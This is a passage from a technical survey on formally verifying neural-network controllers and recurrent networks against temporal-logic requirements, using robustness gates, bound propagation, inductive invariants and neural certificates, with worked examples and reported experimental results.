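The number is STL's robustness value. Hashemi and colleagues' definition, which they take from Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, follows the structure of the formula. If ρ(φ, t) is the value of φ at step t, the rules are:

| Formula | Value at step t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(xₜ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ ∨ ψ | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
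| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ − 1) |

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) leaves out "not" because one can always push negations inward to the atoms, where they only reverse an inequality.

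Suppose that p means "the drone is inside the goal" and that its margins at four successive steps are 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres. "Always p" has the value −0.2 and "eventually p" has 0.5. For "at some step, p holds then and at the next step", the three pairs of neighbouring steps give −0.2, −0.2 and 0.3, so the value is 0.3. As *STL2vec* (2021) notes, a trace satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of exactly 0 is inconclusive.

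The size of the number is informative too. If every margin in the example changed by less than 0.3 metres, the last formula would still hold. But when a formula mixes metres with radians, the minimum compares quantities in different units, and only the sign has a clear meaning.

### Counting gates

Minimum and maximum need nothing that a ReLU network doesn't already have:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b),  min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

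The maximum of two numbers a and b can be written as b + ReLU(a − b). If a is larger, this gives b + (a − b) = a. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and b remains. The minimum is b − ReLU(b − a), so each maximum or minimum gate uses one ReLU. Finding the minimum of n numbers takes n − 1 gates, and if they are arranged as a balanced tree, the depth grows only with the logarithm of n.

The plain expansion of the reach-and-stay formula ◇[0,9] □[0,4] p has 9,765,625 clauses. Written as gates, the formula needs 49, four for each of its ten windows and nine to pick the best window, with no conversion to a normal form. The ten pentagonal landing zones also need 49 gates. With twenty possible starting steps, the reach-and-stay formula needs 99 gates, while even the fully simplified CNF has 1,810 clauses. If p is a rectangle with four inequalities, the original formula needs three more gates at each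 of the fourteen steps, for a total of 91 gates, compared with 7,696 clauses.

"Until" is cheap if the program works backward from the end of the window. For a window from 0 to 9 it starts with u₉ = ψ₉ and computes

uₜ = max(ψₜ, min(φₜ, uₜ₊₁))

down to u₀, which takes 18 gates. This chain is deeper than a balanced tree, so it saves gates at the price of more layers.

Like the Tseitin encoding, the gates give every sub-formula a name. With Tseitin, a solver must guess the values of the true/false variables. A gate's output is instead a node in the graph whose value is determined by the input, so bound propagation can compute a range for "the spot is in zone 3" as it does for any neuron.

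A mistake in this translation would make the verifier prove the wrong statement, and its answer would not reveal the error. To guard against such mistakes, *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) defines a temporal logic for finite traces in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generates the code from those definitions. The paper uses the code to train networks for motion planning, but verification could use the same safeguard.

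### One "or" without a cut

The gates can also produce better bounds than a check of each disjunct on its own. The earlier example had F₁ = x + 0.1 and F₂ = 0.1 − x, with x between −1 and 1, and at least one of them had to be positive. Checking them separately failed until the verifier cut the interval. With a max gate the requirement becomes a bound on

max(F₁, F₂) = F₂ + ReLU(F₁ − F₂) = 0.1 − x + ReLU(2x).

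The ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so it is unstable, and its lower line is α · 2x for any α from 0 to 1. This gives

max(F₁, F₂) ≥ 0.1 + (2α − 1)x.

With α = ½ the x disappears and the lower bound is exactly 0.1, with no split.

The bound is αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂. Setting α to 0 or 1 checks one disjunct alone and gives −0.9. Values in between give weighted averages of the two functions. Here the search for a good slope finds these averages using gradients, though a linear-programming solver would also find them. The same average works if x is replaced by a sum of three inputs, where cutting boxes took 1,916 pieces. It doesn't work for the version in which F₂ bends downward, so the verifier still has to split there.

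How one builds the gate matters. Hashemi and colleagues use a gate with four ReLUs:

min(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

The first two terms always add up to a + b. But if a + b can have either sign, a verifier that encloses each ReLU separately doesn't get exactly a + b back, so the bound is already loose before the terms that compare a and b are added. α,β-CROWN doesn't need this construction, since Li and colleagues list min and max among the operations it supports directly.

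### How errors add up in nested formulas

A lower bound on a max gate uses the ReLU's lower line, whose slope the verifier can choose. A lower bound on a min gate subtracts the ReLU and therefore uses the upper line, which is fixed by the range. Take two inputs u and v between −1 and 1, and require both A = 1.1 + u and B = 1.1 + v to be positive. Each is at least 0.1, as a glance at the ranges shows. In the gate, B − A lies between −2 and 2, so the upper line gives

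min(A, B) ≥ B − ½(B − A) − 1 = ½(A + B) − 1,

which can be as low as −0.9. The gate has turned two trivial proofs into a failed one.

The verifier can easily avoid this by checking A and B as separate jobs, as α,β-CROWN does with any outermost "and", and using gates only further inside the formula. A tool with its own rule for min could also use the fact that the minimum of two values is never below the smaller of their lower bounds.

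Neither remedy helps when the "and" sits inside an "or". Add a third input w, also between −1 and 1, and let

A = 1.1 + u + w,  B = 1.1 + v + w,  C = 0.1 − w.

The requirement is (A > 0 ∧ B > 0) ∨ C > 0. It holds because A and B are always at least 0.1 + w, C is at least 0.1 − w, and one of these two bounds is always at least 0.1. In CNF, the requirement has two clauses, "A > 0 or C > 0" and "B > 0 or C > 0". The average of A and C is 0.6 + ½u, which is at least 0.1, and the average of B and C is also at least 0.1. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so each clause needs one max gate and no split.

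With the whole formula encoded in gates, the inner minimum has the lower bound 0.1 + w + ½(u + v). Averaging this with C cancels w and leaves 0.1 + ¼(u + v), which can be as low as −0.4. No other slope in the max gate gives a better bound. If the inner "and" has four such conditions, each with its own input, the second layer of min gates adds to the loss from the first, and the best bound drops to −0.9, the same as the bound from C alone. The four separate clauses would still each have a bound of 0.1.

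Splitting on the min gate's ReLU fixes this. The gate then outputs A in one case and B in the other, which leaves the clause "A or C" or the clause "B or C". Branch and bound can therefore recover the normal form's clauses as it needs them and leave the rest of the formula unexpanded, which is better than writing out millions of clauses in advance. But the 49 gates can add as many as 49 unstable ReLUs to those already in the network, and the verifier has to determine which are worth splitting.

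### Whole traces in one network

Hashemi and colleagues apply the translation to complete loops. They call the network for the formula STL2NN. It needs no training because the formula determines all its weights. In front of it they put an unrolled loop in which each round computes one new state and copies all earlier states forward. The layers get wider with every round, so they call the result a trapezium network. It takes the starting state and outputs the robustness value. Like any unrolled graph, it can handle formulas that compare different steps.

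In the main experiments, both the controller and the plant are ReLU networks. The plant network is either trained on simulated data or replaced by a linear model. The method bounds the output with star sets, which are sets described by linear constraints. An exact version splits the set at every undecided ReLU, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially. An approximate version keeps a single set that encloses all the pieces. The runs used no parallel computing and did not divide the initial set.

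| Requirement | Horizon | Layers for trace and formula | Exact version | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a region, avoid two others (2 state variables) | 100 | 900 and 15 | proved, 1,167 s | no proof, 35 s |
| reach a region, avoid two others (3 state variables) | 50 | 400 and 14 | proved, 1,903 s | no proof, 43 s |
| cruise control: after coming too close, restore the gap within 3 steps | 53 | 265 and 9 | proved, 260 s | proved, 24 s |
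| visit two regions in order | 32 | 64 and 10 | proved, 78 s | not reported |
| visit three regions in order | 35 | 70 and 16 | proved, 1,955 s | not reported |
| visit four regions in order | 35 | 70 and 18 | proved, 2,369 s | not reported |
| the same, with the last window one step later | 36 | 72 and 18 | refuted, 1,023 s | not reported |

The last four rows use the same small artificial loop and nest one "eventually" inside another, so they do test nested temporal formulas. Going from two regions to three made the run 25 times as long, although the trace grew by only three steps. The formula itself can therefore take a long time to verify even when its network is small. A fourth region added only about a fifth to the running time, so the number of nested operators doesn't predict running time well either.

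The two failures in the first rows show that even a small approximation error can defeat such a proof. In the first, the exact robustness values lie between 0.0150 and 0.0161, but the approximate version only bounds them between −0.032 and 0.026. Most of that error probably comes from the 900 layers of the trace, although Hashemi and colleagues don't measure the two parts separately. For cruise control the margin is at least 15.9, so the approximate version can be much looser and still succeed.

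In another experiment, a linear plant with two state variables had to enter a series of ever smaller regions over 60 steps. Hashemi and colleagues divided the initial set, a square with sides of 10, into 25 smaller squares and proved the requirement for all of them. Each proof took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, and together they took 4.3 hours.

For networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, they use a different argument. If the robustness value changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states, and is at least r at every corner of a small box whose diagonal is shorter than r/L, then it is positive throughout the box. Their program divides boxes until every box passes this test or a corner has a negative value. It took 90 seconds on one small tanh loop. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a horizon of 20 steps, they divided the initial set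 into 64 pieces, most of which took about 40 minutes each. The method depends on a tight bound L, and for plants given by general nonlinear differential equations, the computed bounds were too large for it to reach a conclusion.

These proofs cover bounded formulas with linear atoms, evaluated at the steps of the loop. When the plant is modeled by a trained network, the proofs apply to that network, and extending them to the physical system would require a bound on the difference between the two.

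### Polynomials instead of ReLUs

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) builds on STL2NN to find faults in control software. The controller is an ordinary program with several branches, and the tool explores the possible sequences of branches as a tree. It bounds the robustness value for each group of sequences, discards the groups whose lower bound is positive, and passes the rest to a search for actual violations.

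They argue that ReLU gates make the bounds too loose to be useful, so they replace the gates with polynomials. They write max(a, b) as ½(a + b + |a − b|) and approximate the absolute value by a polynomial in Bernstein form. Such a polynomial always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, so these give its bounds directly. The tool then widens the final bounds by the largest possible approximation error.

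This widening can loosen the bound more than the gate did. For F₁ and F₂ above, a polynomial of degree 8 has a lower bound of 0.1, but its error can be as large as 0.27, which leaves a bound of −0.17. Proving the requirement this way would take a polynomial of degree 64, while the ReLU gate with α = ½ proves it exactly.

Tsujio and colleagues found that their tool beat a ReLU version on a water tank and a car engine, with horizons from 2 to 10 and a limit of three hours per run. The ReLU version, which used α-CROWN for its bounds, could rule out almost nothing and ran out of time. But they measured looseness only in the networks that model the plants, not in the gates. The ReLU plant models also fitted the data much worse. For the tank, the smallest one had a test error of 0.62, against 0.025 for its polynomial counterpart. For the largest polynomial model of the engine, the paper reports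 the excess volume of the computed set as 19% in the text but 1,901% in the table.

The two formulas were also simple. The first requires the tank's level to always stay at or below 8. The second requires the engine to always keep its speed below 100 or its revolutions below 4,300, and it is already in CNF because it is an "and" over time of two-atom "or"s. The experiment therefore supports polynomial models of these plants, but it doesn't show that polynomial gates are better for deeply nested formulas.

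### Turning other properties into robustness queries

Some verifiers can check only robustness, meaning whether one class always has the highest score. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) adds layers to the network so that these tools can check other properties. It negates the property, converts the result to DNF and builds a separate network for each disjunct.

A case is an "and" of linear inequalities on the output y, written as Ay ≤ b. The first added layer computes ReLU(Ay − b), with one neuron per inequality. A neuron outputs 0 if its inequality holds, and otherwise the amount by which it fails. The second layer has two outputs, the sum of these amounts and the constant 0. If the sum is 0, all the inequalities of the case hold and the input violates the original property. So the property holds if, for every case, the first output is always greater than the second, as if the network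 always predicted class 0 rather than class 1.

One of their examples is a classifier for pictures of clothing. If it labels a picture "coat", it must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker". With ten classes, a violation is a single case with ten inequalities: "coat" beats the nine other classes, and "pullover" scores below "sneaker". The reduction therefore produces one network with ten extra ReLUs and one query.

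The bounds can also be tight. For F₁ and F₂, the query has one case, F₁ ≤ 0 ∧ F₂ ≤ 0, and the added layers compute ReLU(F₁) + ReLU(F₂). Choosing slope 1 for both lower lines gives the lower bound F₁ + F₂ = 0.2, which proves the requirement without a split.

The reduction scales poorly because it produces a separate network for each case in the violation's DNF. For the ten pentagonal landing zones, it would produce 9,765,625 networks, each with ten extra neurons. A network of min and max gates handles the same requirement in one query. Shriver and colleagues designed their reduction for compatibility, which it improved. They compared 13 verifiers on 19 sets of benchmark problems. Of the 223 combinations that could in principle work, 68 worked without their software and 166 with it.

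### What the added layers leave unchanged

The gates take the states x₀, x₁, …, x_H as inputs, so earlier layers must compute those states. In Hashemi and colleagues' longest example, computing them took 900 of the 915 layers. If the verifier's range for x₉ is too wide, no encoding of the formula can make up for it, so error still grows over steps as before.

The horizon must also be finite, because "always" without a time window would be a minimum over infinitely many numbers.

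The translation also assumes that every atom can be written as an inequality. "The distance is at least 2 metres" can be, but "the picture shows a stop sign" has no known formula in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that verification tools handle only properties expressible as logical constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), a short position paper, proposes requirements such as "if the object is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and uses methods from explainable AI to read "red" and "octagonal" from inside the trained network. This gives each atom the number that a min or max gate needs. But a proof about that number tells us about red objects only to the extent that the number matches what people mean by "red", and no verifier can check that match without a definition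 of "red".

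## Proving a property for unlimited time from one-step conditions

Unrolling, set propagation and min and max gates all require a finite number of steps. But a property that holds forever can have a short proof by induction, which shows that the property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For example, the tent map sends every point in the interval from 0 to 1 back into that interval, so a state that starts there stays there.

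### A set that no step leaves

To prove that a loop xₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ) never reaches a bad state, one needs a set I of states with three properties:

1. I contains every starting state.
2. If x is in I, then g(x) is in I.
3. I contains no bad state.

The first two conditions imply that every state of every trace lies in I, and the third implies that none of these states is bad. A set that meets all three conditions is called an inductive invariant. In the example of the aircraft that had to pass a balloon, the states where the sideways offset plus the number of remaining steps is at least three form an inductive invariant, provided that the controller's advice never leads out of this set.

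Each condition applies g at most once, so it can be posed as a query to a single-pass verifier. The time horizon no longer matters, but someone has to supply I.

The loop that turns its state by 45 degrees per round starts in the square [−1, 1]², and both coordinates must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 forever. This requirement holds, but set propagation with boxes fails to prove it in the second round. The obvious candidate for I is the safe box. It contains the starting square and no bad state, but it isn't invariant, because its corner (1.5, 1.5) turns to (0, 2.12), which is outside the box. This rules out the candidate but doesn't refute the requirement, since no trace from the starting square reaches that corner.

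The disc x² + y² ≤ 2 works. It contains the square, whose corners lie exactly on its edge. It fits into the safe box, because its radius is about 1.41. And one turn sends (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), for which

(x − y)²/2 + (x + y)²/2 = x² + y²,

so no state ever leaves the disc. This proves the requirement for unlimited time.

This check takes one line of algebra, but a tool that works with bounds can't complete it. Over the surrounding box, the second condition is "x² + y² > 2, or the next state is in the disc". However small the verifier makes its boxes, some straddle the circle, and neither half of the "or" holds throughout those boxes. A different candidate region wouldn't help, because a turn preserves area. Any invariant region must therefore map exactly onto itself, which leaves no margin at the edge. This also rules out every upright box, since a box turned by 45 degrees is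 no longer upright. If each round also shrinks the state by 20%, one half of the "or" always holds by at least 0.43, and the verifier can finish.

### Induction over several steps

k-induction keeps the safe set as the claim but assumes more about the past. In the base case, one proves that the first k states of every trace are safe. In the induction step, one proves that whenever k consecutive states are safe, the next one is safe too. For k = 1 this is ordinary induction with the safe set as I.

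The turning loop needs only k = 2 and no disc. The first two states of every trace are safe, because the starting square reaches ±1 and, after one turn, ±1.41. A state in the safe box is in the box again two rounds later, because two rounds make a quarter turn, which maps the box to itself. Everything here is linear, so propagating bounds from the output back to the input gives exact bounds.

The graph now contains k linked copies of the loop, as in unrolling, but k doesn't grow with the time for which the property must hold. For some safe loops, no k is large enough. Suppose a loop starts with x = 0 and doubles x in each round, and x must never exceed 1. The loop keeps x at 0, but the induction step must also cover states that the loop never reaches. For any k, starting from x = 1.5/2ᵏ gives k safe states, ending at 0.75, and then the unsafe state 1.5, so the induction step fails. The invariant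 x ≤ 0 excludes these states and can be proved with one-step induction.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually describe an invariant by a function. A barrier function h is at least 0 on I and negative on every bad state, and its one-step condition is

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α between 0 and 1. Along a trace, h(xₖ) is then at least (1 − α)ᵏh(x₀), which never becomes negative. For the disc, h = 2 − x² − y². With α = 1 the condition says only that the next state is in I, while a smaller α also limits how quickly the state may approach the edge.

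Li and colleagues give the version for a plant that moves continuously. If F(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the controller, the condition is

∇h(x) · F(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes along a trajectory. The value of h may decrease inside I, but not at the edge, where h = 0. α,β-CROWN adds to the graph the operations that compute the gradient ∇h and bounds them like any others. Such a proof also covers the motion between steps, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously.

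A related condition is that some permitted command would keep the state in I, even if the controller doesn't choose it. This puts a "there is" inside a "for all", which verifiers don't normally support. But if the plant is linear in the command and the permitted commands form a polygon, the best command is always at a corner, so Li and colleagues replace the "there is" with a maximum over the corners.

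A Lyapunov function V proves convergence. It is 0 at the target state x\* and positive everywhere else, and on a set S that no trace leaves it satisfies

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ > 0. Each step then removes at least a fixed fraction of V, so V tends to 0 and the state to x\*. Li and colleagues choose as S the part of a box B where V is below a threshold ρ, and they turn the condition on S into an "or" over the whole box:

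V(x) ≥ ρ ∨ (V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) ∧ g(x) ∈ B).

This also proves that no trace leaves S. If x is in S, the left half is false, so the next state is in B and V is still below ρ there.

In the turning loop with 20% shrinking, V = x² + y² falls to 0.64 of its value in each round, so κ can be 0.36. Let B be the box in which x and y each range from −1.5 to 1.5. B is not invariant, because its corners land on an axis 1.70 from the origin, outside the box. With ρ = 3.5, however, the condition holds, which proves that every trace starting in the part of B within 1.87 of the origin converges to the origin. If we instead propagate boxes through the same loop one round at a time, they grow without limit.

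At x\*, both sides of the inequality are 0, so a verifier that needs a positive margin fails near the target. Li and colleagues' example code therefore allows a small tolerance and checks V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This condition no longer proves convergence to a point, but it does ensure that V decreases whenever it is above 10⁻⁵ and can't rise back above that level. Together with the check that the state stays in the box, this proves that the state reaches any slightly larger level set and remains there. For a vehicle that must reach a region G and stay, this is the property ◇□G, which no finite trace could prove or disprove.

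### Ranking functions and full temporal logic

A simpler function, called a ranking function, is enough to prove "eventually G" alone. A ranking function r is never negative and falls by at least 1 in every step until the state is in G, so a trace that starts with r(x₀) = 40 reaches G within 40 steps. Different starting states may take different numbers of steps, and the proof doesn't need a fixed horizon.

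A ranking function must fall by at least a fixed amount per step, because a value can shrink at every step without ever reaching 0, as a positive number does when a loop keeps halving it. In the shrinking turn, let G be the disc of radius 0.1. Outside G, V is above 0.01 and loses 36% per step, so it falls by at least 0.0036, and V/0.0036 is a ranking function. This proves that every trace from the starting square reaches G within 553 steps. The proof is valid even though the bound is very loose, since each of these traces needs at most 12 steps.

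Small changes to the condition cover other temporal forms. In each row, r is at least 0 on a set I that contains the starting states, and the condition must hold for every x in I.

| Requirement | One-step condition |
|---|---|
| ◇G: reach G | x ∈ G, or both g(x) ∈ I and r(g(x)) ≤ r(x) − 1 |
| □◇G: keep returning to G | g(x) ∈ I, and either x ∈ G or r(g(x)) ≤ r(x) − 1 |
| ◇□G: reach G and eventually stay | g(x) ∈ I and r(g(x)) ≤ r(x), and either x ∈ G or r(g(x)) ≤ r(x) − 1 |

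In the second row, r may increase to any value while the state is in G. In the third row, r can never increase, and every step that starts outside G lowers it by at least 1, so only finitely many such steps can occur. All three conditions stay small in CNF if I and G are simple. The choice of r now accounts for the nesting of temporal operators, which produced millions of clauses over a finite horizon.

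Automata can be used for formulas of any shape because, as Manganaris and colleagues note, every LTL formula can be translated into an automaton that reads infinite traces. One such automaton, the Büchi automaton, has finitely many states, some of them marked, and accepts a trace if it can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

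In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) build the automaton for the negated requirement, which accepts exactly the violations, and run it alongside the system. Their certificate assigns a value to each pair of a system state and an automaton state. The value must never rise, and it must fall whenever the automaton leaves a marked state. Since the value can't fall forever, the automaton visits marked states only finitely often on every trace, so no trace violates the requirement.

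Their worked example is a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again, and repeats. It must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The automaton for the negation of this requirement waits, then at some point guesses "never full again" or "never empty again" and moves to a marked state for that guess. The certificate's value is 14 while the automaton waits. In the "never full again" state, the value is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full, so it counts down from at most 14 to 1. When it reaches 1, the buffer is full, so the guess was wrong and the automaton has no move left. Each guess therefore fails after a bounded number of steps.

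### Finding a certificate

Someone still has to find I, V or r. One common method trains a small neural network to be the certificate. The program samples steps of the system and trains the network until it satisfies the one-step conditions on all of them. A verifier or logic solver then looks for any step that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the program adds that step to the training data and starts again. If none exists, the proof is complete, regardless of how the network was trained.

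Giacobbe and colleagues tested this on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, using networks with only 8 and 5 hidden neurons and a limit of five hours per task. Their program completed 180 tasks, while the best commercial tool completed 156 and two academic tools completed 117 and 57. Random sampling covered the designs so well that only four tasks needed another round of training after a counterexample. Checking took longer than training on almost all tasks. In these tests, the network serves as the proof and the system is a digital circuit with finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle. A loop with a neural controller would add a second, often larger network to every check.

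On one of the ten designs, a VGA display controller, the program completed none of its ten tasks. Training got stuck, and the network never satisfied the conditions, even on the sampled steps. The commercial tool proved all ten, so the requirements do hold for this design.

Failing to find a certificate does not show that the loop violates the requirement. The search may be limited to certificates of the wrong shape, so a program that tries only upright boxes will search forever on the turning loop. Training may also miss a certificate that exists, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to confirm a correct one. Every safe loop has at least one invariant, the set of all its reachable states, but that set may have no description that a program could write down. Because safety over unlimited time is undecidable, no search procedure can succeed on every safe loop.

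The certificate can also be hard to verify because it wasn't trained to be easy to verify. Li and colleagues report that training on counterexamples often needs a specially prepared starting network and may produce a model that is hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which includes the verifier's lower bound in the training objective. Gradient methods can optimize this bound because it depends smoothly enough on the network's weights. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model took a fifth of the time to verify.

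In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) calls the combination of a proof rule and a trained certificate a neural proof. His informal overview extends the idea to systems with random disturbances, where the conditions apply to the certificate's average value after the next step. He lists rules for reaching a goal, for returning to it repeatedly, for staying safe with a given probability, and for all properties that automata on infinite traces can express. A program can also train the controller together with its certificate. Most of the rules he describes are sufficient conditions, and he calls the study of when a certificate must exist newer and less explored.

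### Putting the plant into the query

In theory, each condition is a single-pass query, but in 2023 this often did not hold in practice. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) tried two ways of using a neural-network verifier to check whether a given set is invariant for a simple maze. The state is a position (x, y), the network outputs a command (a, b), and the next position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b).

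They first tried to include the plant in the conditions on the network's input and output, but the equation x′ = x + 0.1a relates a network input to an output, and the verifiers they considered didn't accept such constraints. Next, they tried to make the plant part of the network. This required adding the network's input to its output, which the verifiers typically didn't support. A second version of the maze modeled noise by multiplying each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. This was also difficult to encode because a network computes one output for each input, while the noisy plant has many possible next states.

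Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the condition in two. A neural-network tool bounds the commands over a box of positions, and the logic solver Z3 checks whether any command within those bounds can take the plant from that box out of the candidate set. If none can, the box needs no further checking. If every next state reachable from the box under those bounds lies outside the candidate set, the set isn't invariant. Otherwise, the program cuts the box into four and tries again.

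The two tools exchange only bounds, so this method loses the link between the network's command and the plant's state, but splitting the state interval into pieces can compensate for this. In the earlier loop, the command is u = −½x and the next state is x + u. Suppose the interval from −1 to 1 is split at 0. For x between 0 and 1, u lies between −½ and 0, so the next state lies between −½ and 1. By symmetry, the other half gives a next state between −1 and ½. Both ranges lie within the original interval, so two pieces are enough to prove that it is invariant.

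In the maze, the candidate was a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region, and the controllers had two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. The baseline gave the whole condition to Z3 at once. Some of the results for the noise-free maze were:

| Neurons per layer | Z3 alone | Split condition | Number of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | 8 |
| 128 | no answer in an hour | 2.2 s, not invariant | 64 |
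| 512 | no answer in an hour | 3.0 s | 60 |
| 1,024 | no answer in an hour | 1.9 s | 38 |

With noise, the split condition confirmed the invariant for all nine networks, each in under six seconds. Running time was more closely related to the number of cuts than to the size of the network. The 128-neuron controller may still be safe despite its result, because the state that leaves the rectangle may be unreachable or may stay inside the larger safe region. The maze is an easy case because it has only two state variables and a linear plant, and the researchers supplied the rectangle themselves. The proof covers only staying in the safe region, but the controller's task was to reach a goal.

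The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN removes most of these obstacles. Its graph can contain the plant, controller and certificate together. The first code example in Li and colleagues' tutorial computes x + 0.1 · N(x) for a network N, which has the same form as the maze's plant. Bounded noise becomes an additional input w, and the verifier has to prove the condition for every x and every w in a box. Li and colleagues' condition lets the noise raise V by a limited amount per step. If the noise can add at most v and each step otherwise removes a fraction κ of V, then V stays below ρ as long as v ≤ κρ.

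Keeping everything in one graph also preserves the link between the network and the plant that the split method loses. The tool still needs a candidate, a rule for every operation in the plant, and a bounded range for the noise.

### Queries derived from a proof about the plant

Control engineers have already proved invariants for many machines, usually without any particular controller in mind. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse these proofs. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that combine computation with differential equations. Their method starts from a proof in this logic that a control envelope, a rule stating which commands are allowed in which states, keeps the plant safe forever. From the proof, software derives a formula that is true exactly when a command obeys the envelope. The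 query for the network is then

"Is there a state in the invariant for which the network's command breaks the envelope?"

If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the network's loop inherits the proof and is safe for unlimited time.

A simple version of their cruise-control example shows what such a query contains. A car follows another at a gap p and closes in at speed v. It can brake at a rate of up to B, and it may update its acceleration only every T seconds. The invariant is that the gap exceeds the braking distance, p > v²/(2B). The envelope always allows full braking. It allows another acceleration a if the gap will still be long enough at the next update:

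p − vT − ½aT² > (v + aT)²/(2B),

assuming that the car is still closing in by then. The differential equations have disappeared from the query, because the proof about the envelope has dealt with them, including the motion between updates. What remains concerns one evaluation of the network. But it multiplies the input v by the output a, and its "and"s and "or"s follow the cases of the envelope. Standard verifiers accept neither.

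Teuber and colleagues' second contribution, Mosaic, translates such queries by enclosing each polynomial between piecewise-linear bounds and giving each atom of the specification a true/false variable, as a logic solver would. For each input region, it collects all the ways the outputs could be unsafe, so the verifier analyses that region only once. A counterexample reported by the verifier may exist only because of the linear bounds, so Mosaic checks the original polynomials exactly in the surrounding region where the network is linear. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

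The largest test of Mosaic used a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The queries had up to 112 different atoms and were nested up to nine levels deep. Writing out every case, as DNNV does, could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000. Deeply nested specifications can therefore be manageable if the program discards impossible combinations before calling the verifier.

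There were eight networks, one for each previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues left out the advice "clear of conflict" and proved two of the networks safe when the other aircraft flies level, in about 20 minutes each. One of the two proofs needed the exact check on polynomials. The other six networks were unsafe. For each of them, the program found a first counterexample after 2 to 83 minutes and took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list every region of failure, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one case the pilot is already climbing, the network advises a steep descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft may climb or descend, even the two networks proved safe for level flight have counterexamples.

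A command that breaks the envelope need not lead to an accident, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary. This is why the simulated near-collision matters as evidence. The method also depends on an expert proof about the plant, which exists for cruise control and collision avoidance but not for every machine. The 270 ReLUs are few compared with the 2,048 neurons in the largest maze controller, although the maze has a much simpler plant and specification.

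Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. They say the current bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

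## Recurrent networks and text generation

In the loops described so far, the plant usually carried the state from one step to the next. In recurrent networks and language models, part of what the model computes at one step becomes an input at the next, so even a requirement about a single answer can involve hundreds of evaluations of the model.

### How a hidden state carries over

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with each item. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) illustrates this with a network that stores a single number m. At each step it reads an input x, outputs ReLU(m + x) and stores the output as the new m. Starting from m = 0, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

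Suppose every input to a recurrent network lies between −3 and 3, and the output must stay below 16 for five steps. Unrolling turns this into an ordinary query about five linked copies of the network. In a closed loop without disturbances, the starting state determines all later states, but here each copy receives new inputs. A sequence of 45 items with 40 numbers each has 1,800 inputs, which is far too many for a verifier to split the input region into boxes.

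Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues were the first to verify recurrent networks by unrolling them (*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, 2019). They checked whether a pendulum balanced by a controller with 16 hidden units could lean too far to the left after one to eight steps. Their specification language had no nested temporal operators. A condition could contain "or" but not "and", because the solver needed its negation as a plain list of linear inequalities.

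They compared two ways of arranging the unrolled graph. One multiplied all inputs by their weights at the start, while the other passed each input along unchanged until the step that used it. From four steps on, the second was always faster, and its eight-step queries took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 240 to 693 for the first. But these fast answers are probably counterexamples. For the widest permitted angle, the time dropped from 32 seconds at seven steps to 0.7 at eight, which would make sense if the pendulum first leans too far at step eight and the solver has to find only one such trace. A proof over eight steps could take much longer.

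### Bounding the hidden state

Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling by using an invariant that depends on time. In the example, m is 0 at step 1 and can grow by at most 3 per step, so the candidate is m ≤ 3(t − 1). They replace the memory by an ordinary input m, add the step number t as another input, and ask two questions about a single copy of the network:

1. Is there an x between −3 and 3, a t between 1 and 5 and an m ≤ 3(t − 1) for which ReLU(m + x) exceeds 3t?
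2. For the same inputs, can the output reach 16?

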